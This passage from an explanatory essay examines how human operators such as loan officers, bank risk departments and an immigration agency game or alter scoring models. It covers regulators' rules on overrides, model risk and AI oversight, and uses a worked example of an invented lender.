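These models usually assume that the person being scored does the manipulating. In Kenya, a participant who wanted to look like a frequent caller had to make the calls. A loan officer only has to type a different number, and he can reuse what he learns on every later applicant. His main deterrent is the risk of detection, which the lender can raise for a given field by auditing it, whereas the Kenyan researchers had to take the cost of an extra phone call as given.

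An officer paid a fee for each loan also has no reason to make the small improvements to every figure that the formula for x′ implies. He changes only the applications that narrowly fail. A lender that applied the Kenyan method unchanged would expect the wrong pattern of false entries and mark down many honest ones.

Gaming ability now varies between officers, so an applicant's score depends partly on who served her. At the invented lender, 25 of the 100 officers understate debts. If the lender raises the cut-off by one band to allow for this, the 750 fifth-band applicants whom honest officers serve each month will fail. The other 250 may still pass, because their officers can lift them by another band. Correcting for each officer separately would be more accurate on average, but it would penalise honest applicants for being served by a dishonest officer.

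A fairer use of the method is to put less weight on the fields that officers can easily falsify and more on fetched data, though this still loses information when the typed figures are true. The lender also should not simply add more fields in the hope that officers cannot falsify them all. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Niehaus and others on targeting benefits to the poor, which found that extra poverty indicators can make targeting worse when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

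The lender would also have to measure how difficult and risky it is for officers to falsify applications, without paying them to falsify real ones. It could give them old applications with known outcomes, as Cole and colleagues did, and reward them for getting particular scores. But officers who know this is a test face no risk of punishment, and may falsify more freely than they would at work.

### Whether to keep the formula secret

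Many organisations instead keep the formula secret and refit it from time to time in case people have worked it out. The argument is that disclosure helps the people the model is meant to catch, since a tax cheat who knows what triggers an audit can avoid one. The FBI has used this argument to withhold details of devices that track mobile phones, and New York's police department used it to resist handing over data on whom its officers had stopped and searched.

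Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under narrow conditions. The model must rely on a *proxy*, or stand-in, that is only loosely tied to what the organisation wants to know. People must be able to change that proxy in practice, and the change must make the decisions worse. A borrower who raises her score by paying off debts, for example, does not make them worse. Complicated models are even harder to game because people cannot easily tell which changes would help them.

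They also point out that disclosure can be partial. A lender could reveal which facts it uses but not how many points each is worth. Organisations have reasons to exaggerate the danger of disclosure, since secrecy protects them from criticism and may be cheaper than building a model that is harder to game. The Kenyan results partly support this view. Disclosure made the models less accurate, but a better-designed rule removed about two-thirds of the loss.

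Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can seldom falsify the data a model uses, so they have to change their real behaviour. This argument is weaker for operators, who often enter the data themselves. Recorded debt, for example, closely tracks real debt only if the officer types the true figure. In Colombia, poverty scores showed a sharp break at the cut-off only after municipal officials had received the formula.

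But the formula is also harder to keep secret from operators. An officer at the invented lender sees the data and the result for 1,200 applications a year, which is enough to learn roughly what matters without seeing the formula. Officers at the European bank saw a new rating after every change they made. When operators can experiment like this, secrecy mostly hides the formula from the public, who have less chance to misuse it.

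The lender could therefore show applicants the data it holds about them and the main reasons for a refusal, but hide the exact score from officers until the decision is final. An applicant could then correct a false entry that had hurt her, but she would have little reason to report one that had helped her. Showing applicants their data would thus do more to expose a caseworker who wrongly closes claims than a loan officer who understates debts.

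## Rules for central oversight, and what happens when the centre has a stake

A lender can lock data fields or change its officers' pay only if someone has noticed a problem and has the authority to act on it. Banks have the longest documented history of assigning these responsibilities. At a large US bank, developers build a model and validators test whether it works. Internal auditors check that the validators do their job, and examiners from a government regulator check the bank as a whole.

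### Who checks the checkers

This division of work became standard through *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators wanted banks to subject each model to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get it changed. Validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, and should be able to take their findings to senior managers. A bank can judge validators' influence by how often their work has led it to change a model. Auditors who have helped to validate models should not assess the overall system of checks.

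The regulators also warned banks not to rely too much on complaints from a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Suppose the invented lender's model wrongly rejects 100 applicants a month and wrongly accepts another 100, and the lender's officers can recognise both kinds of error. If they report half of the wrong rejections, which lose them a fee, and none of the wrong acceptances, which earn them one, the central team will receive 50 complaints a month that the model is too strict and none that it is too lenient.

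### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Banks should still compare a model's output with real outcomes and monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable. But the new text is less specific about what banks should do and does not mention overrides.

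| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Examine the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |
| Errors that persist | Redevelop the model | Adjustment or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally separate from developers and users, with no stake in the result | Independent enough to stay objective |
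| Feedback from users | Useful but often one-sided | Useful |

Under the 2011 guidance, a high override rate was often a sign that the model needed revision, as were overrides that consistently improved the results. Banks that analysed overrides well will probably continue to do so under the new guidance, which still allows it, but banks that never analysed them have one less reason to start.

Under the 2026 text, banks should address conflicts of interest. Its example is a mismatch of incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. It does not mention the conflict of a loan officer whose bonus depends on the score. By comparing predictions with outcomes, a bank could still find that loans just above the cut-off default too often, but this would not show that it needs to check who entered the data.

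The guidance is not binding, and the regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The invented lender makes 72,000 loans a year, which would total $720 million if the average loan were $10,000. A US bank lending that much would probably have far less than $30 billion in assets unless it had other large businesses.

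The new definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A credit scorecard still counts, because statisticians derive its points from data. A manager's own rule, such as refusing anyone with debts above €10,000, falls outside the definition, even though an officer can get past it as easily as a scorecard by understating the applicant's debts.

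### An older rule about overrides

The notice that announced the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which was much more specific about operators. In the 1997 document, examiners listed excessive overrides among the problems they had found at banks. They wanted banks to set a maximum override rate, record the reason for each override and phase out the kinds that did not prove effective. They distinguished overrides based on bank policy, on information missing from the model and on "gut feeling".

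The OCC also defined the override rate so that frequent overrides are harder to hide. It divided the number of approvals below the cut-off by the number of applicants who scored below it, rather than by all applicants. Anna's five overrides a month are 5% of all her applications, but only 40 of her applicants score below the cut-off, so her rate by the OCC's method is 12.5%. The OCC calculated a separate rate for applicants the bank refused even though they passed.

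Some banks sent applications near the cut-off to a person for review and did not count the results as overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told examiners to use the upper end of the review range as the cut-off. Suppose the invented lender reviews all 2,000 applications in bands four and five and approves 1,200 of them. It might report no overrides, but under the OCC's method it overrode the cut-off for 1,200 of the 5,000 applicants below the upper end of the range, or 24%. Many of those approvals may be sound, but the lender would have to check them.

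In the 1997 document, the OCC also warned that staff could treat applicants unequally by describing their information subjectively before entering it, or by helping only some of them to improve their applications. It wanted controls before, during and after scoring. These were meant to prevent illegal discrimination, but they would also help stop officers from earning undeserved bonuses.

It also recommended a log of events that affect lending, such as a new sales campaign or a change of strategy, which many banks did not keep. Such a log would help a central team tell gaming from a change in customers, because the team could check whether a shift in scores began with the campaign or with a new bonus.

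### Generative AI in banks

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because the regulators considered both too new and fast-changing. Banks must still manage the risks of both through their ordinary risk management. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners at the OCC and the Federal Reserve raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. They ask, among other things, how a bank arranges human review.

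On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework ranks systems mainly by the harm they could do, how much they can do on their own and how closely people oversee them. The OCC points out that a simple program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

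The framework creates no new requirements. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Some banks will presumably still read it to learn what examiners might ask.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human control. A person can approve each output before the bank uses it, or can watch the system and intervene when necessary. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, for high-stakes uses, examiners may ask whether these people have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A loan officer paid by volume could have all three and still approve a doubtful application, so human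 review can add errors as well as catch the system's.

Even a well-meaning reviewer may miss many errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers tell users to check an AI system's work but seldom give them the means to do it, and that long use of automation weakens the skills that checking requires. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but a bank could easily test the first point by inserting known errors into the cases it sends for review and counting how many the reviewers catch.

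### British and European rules

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has its own model risk principles, in force since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. They cover listing and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk, including controls on adjustments that managers make to a model's output. These controls bring some overrides under formal review, although the principles deal more with managers who adjust the results for a whole portfolio than with an officer who changes the debts recorded for one applicant.

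The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of organisation. With some exceptions, it classifies systems as high-risk if they score people's creditworthiness or decide their eligibility for public benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to recognise their own tendency to trust it too much. The Act therefore treats the override mainly as a safeguard, unlike the OCC, which in 1997 mainly sought to limit it.

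Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Applications could meet the data standard even if officers had understated some of the debts, because the Act's wording is aimed more at unsuitable data than at false data. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks have separate arrangements. A welfare agency that takes a year to discover a wrong payment would need to keep its logs for longer than six months.

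Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. This could reveal drift across many customers, but a provider would struggle to see that one agency's caseworkers were closing claims without reading them. The Act also requires protection against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter a system's output, but this does not cover loan officers who game a system they are authorised to use.

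These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Most of these rules therefore address how well a model performs and affect operators only indirectly. The clearest exception is the European capital rule that requires someone who does not benefit from a loan to complete or approve the borrowing company's risk rating. The 1997 and 2011 US provisions on overrides came fairly close to addressing operators directly, but neither is still in effect.

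### Banks that estimate their own risk

All of this assumes that the central team wants accurate scores, but a bank's risk department may have reasons to prefer scores that are too favourable. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Since the Basel II reforms, many large banks have been able to use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and loans they rate as safer require less capital.

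For example, a bank with €1 billion of loans might have to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted value. If its model produces an average risk weight of 50%, the bank needs €40 million. A more optimistic model that produces a weight of 40% reduces this to €32 million, and the bank can use the other €8 million to support more lending. To the regulator, the bank's risk department is now an operator, because it supplies the inputs, gains from a favourable result and may leave part of the later loss to others.

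Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied this change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks there moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank could have some loans under its own models and others under fixed standard weights. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than those under the standard weights, yet required less capital.

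The banks' underreporting of risk doesn't fit an honest mistake very well. They charged higher interest on the loans made under their models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they reported to the regulator. The underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it. However, the financial crisis began soon after the change, so even models built honestly in good years would have predicted too few defaults.

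Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to a company together and each makes its own estimate of the chance of default. Differences between these estimates can't be due to differences between borrowers. Across portfolios, the estimates differed by up to about one percentage point, and banks with less capital tended to report lower risk.

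Plosser and Santos also found that the same bank's estimates became more favourable when its capital was lower. Banks' estimates can differ because they honestly disagree about a company or because some use more cautious models, but neither would explain this change within a single bank.

### Trading losses that were too frequent

A third study, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, looked at banks' trading in securities. Each bank reported its *value at risk*, an amount that its daily losses should exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. A bank that reports too low a figure needs less capital at first, but its losses will exceed the figure more often.

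Under the Basel rules of the time, regulators set the capital requirement at 3 times the reported figure if losses had exceeded that figure no more than four times in the past year. The multiplier rose to at least 3.4 after five such losses and to 4 after ten. This penalised banks for reporting too little risk, but they could often escape the penalty. A bank with a 2% chance of exceeding its reported figure each day would do so five times a year on average, but in about 44% of years it would do so four times or fewer and avoid the penalty. A bank that reported its risk accurately would still incur the penalty by chance in about one year in nine.

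Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. This pattern could partly reflect models that adapted too slowly, because turbulent markets can both reduce a bank's capital and produce surprising losses. The researchers therefore also used the jump in the multiplier, which changes what a bank gains from underreporting risk. The results again supported the explanation that banks underreport risk when they are short of capital.

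None of the three studies can show what anyone in a risk department intended. A bank may have several defensible models and choose the one that requires the least capital. Each validator could truthfully approve that model, and the bank's reports would still be too optimistic.

### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

A public agency can also change a tool to produce the result it wants. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain while their immigration cases continue. The software rates a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It could originally recommend release, though officers could override it. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017.

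Civil liberties lawyers in New York later obtained ICE's records through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. From 2013 to June 2017, the New York office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%. In 2020 a federal judge issued a preliminary order requiring the office to stop applying a no-release policy and consider each person individually.

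The software changed at about the same time as detention policy became much stricter, so the figures do not show how many people ICE detained because of the software. An elected government may also adopt a stricter policy within the law, and officers would then have reason to want a tool that reflects it. The objection is that the tool still looked like an assessment of individual risk when it could no longer reach one of the possible conclusions.

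Ordinary monitoring could have made the change look like an improvement. Suppose the old tool recommended release for 100 low-risk people, and officers released 47 and overrode it in the other 53 cases. If the new tool recommended detention for all 100 and officers released three, the override rate would fall from 53% to 3%, because the tool's recommendations now matched what officers were doing. Tests for input drift would also miss the change if the people and their risk ratings stayed the same.

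An overseer would have to compare the two versions of the software to discover this. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to log every change to a model's code and let only approved people make changes. These controls would record such a change, but they would not prevent it if the people who approve changes want it.

### Independence, access and a duty to act

Separating validators from developers protects a bank from developers who overrate their own model, but it does much less when the whole bank gains from the error. The private auditors in Gujarat were formally separate from the plants they inspected, but they reported honestly only after the plants stopped choosing and paying them. Someone outside the bank has to do at least some of the checks on its capital model, because everyone inside works for the party that benefits.

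An outside overseer also needs the original records. Regulators collect estimates from many banks, so Plosser and Santos could compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower, which one bank's own auditors could not have done. In New York, the lawyers needed individual decisions over several years because a published average would not have separated low-risk people from the rest. The federal agency that oversees organ transplants discovered altered responses only when it looked beyond the final data.

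A regulator or an approved researcher can examine records in a secure system and publish only totals. Full publication could expose the private information in loan files and detention records, and a detailed description of a lender's checks could help an officer avoid them. The regulator or researcher should be able to choose the records without the organisation's help, because an organisation that selects its own sample can leave out the awkward cases.

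A finding is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. The committee that reviewed organ allocations each month closed almost every case without action. But when risk managers at the US bank with the volume bonus reported higher defaults, the bank ended the bonus. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should act on evidence of poor performance, and control staff should have the authority to restrict a model. The Federal Reserve text of 2026 leaves more to the bank's judgement. That is reasonable for small or doubtful deviations, but it makes it easier for a bank to postpone a decision about large ones.

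An organisation can decide in advance how to respond to a flag. The invented lender could require someone from another branch to check five of an officer's files within a month, and record the result, whenever he passes the limit of 18 out of 20. If the lender decides to do nothing, a named manager must give the reason in writing. The lender can follow this rule without presuming that the officer is guilty, and a manager who benefits from his sales can't quietly ignore the flag.

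### What monitoring costs

Regulators have accepted part of the objection that oversight is too expensive. The OCC (2026) presented the April revision as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

A rough calculation for the invented lender shows when the objection is strongest. Suppose each repaid loan earns €300 and each default costs €4,000. The 200 loans a month that depend on false debt figures default at 10%, so the lender earns €54,000 on the 180 that are repaid and loses €80,000 on the 20 that default, a net loss of €26,000. To look for gaming, it checks 50 random files and five from each of the 25 flagged officers, 175 in all. At one hour per file and €50 an hour, the checks cost €8,750, so they pay for themselves if they prevent about a third of the gaming.

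A lender one-tenth the size with the same problem would lose €2,600 a month. It would have fewer flagged officers, but it would still need about 50 random files for an equally informative sample, and checking those alone would cost €2,500. This supports lighter rules for small banks. But the calculation leaves out the damage that false entries do to the next model, and it does not apply to welfare or detention, where most of the loss falls on someone other than the organisation that pays for the checks.

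### Watching the staff

Detailed logs also expose honest employees to suspicion. An officer who knows that the central team counts every trial may stop correcting real mistakes, and an applicant whose debt was recorded wrongly would then be refused a loan she deserved. Officers may also resent a system that records each keystroke. The logs that would have helped the European bank most held only the values entered, the times and the results, so a lender has little reason to add cameras or read its officers' messages.

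European law may apply to the monitoring as well as to the credit model. The AI Act generally treats AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so software that searches for dishonest officers could need human oversight and records. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. These requirements would add to the cost of monitoring, but they would also give an officer with unusual but honest applicants a better chance to explain them.

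The log will not deter officers who do not know about it, as happened at the European bank. The lender can explain what it records and what happens after a flag without revealing which patterns trigger one.

### Keeping useful discretion

Monitoring can also make operators defer too much to the model. If a manager counts each override against the officer who made it, the officer's safest course is to agree with the model even when it is wrong. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could partly compensate for a faulty score because they were free to disagree with it. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that relying on automation weakens people's skills, staff who seldom exercise their judgement will also be worse at noticing later faults.

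The 2011 guidance's sensible answer was to judge overrides by their results and treat good ones as evidence about the model. If Anna's borrowers with signed job contracts repay as well as those who passed, the lender could add a field for such contracts. Other officers' applicants would then benefit from what she had noticed, and the lender could check the contracts.

This takes time, because one officer's overrides produce few defaults, but the lender can combine overrides made for the same reason across all officers. If 100 officers each approve two applicants a month because of a signed contract, the lender will have 2,400 such loans after a year. A 5% default rate would produce about 120 defaults, give or take 11, which is easy to distinguish from the 192 expected at the fourth band's 8%.
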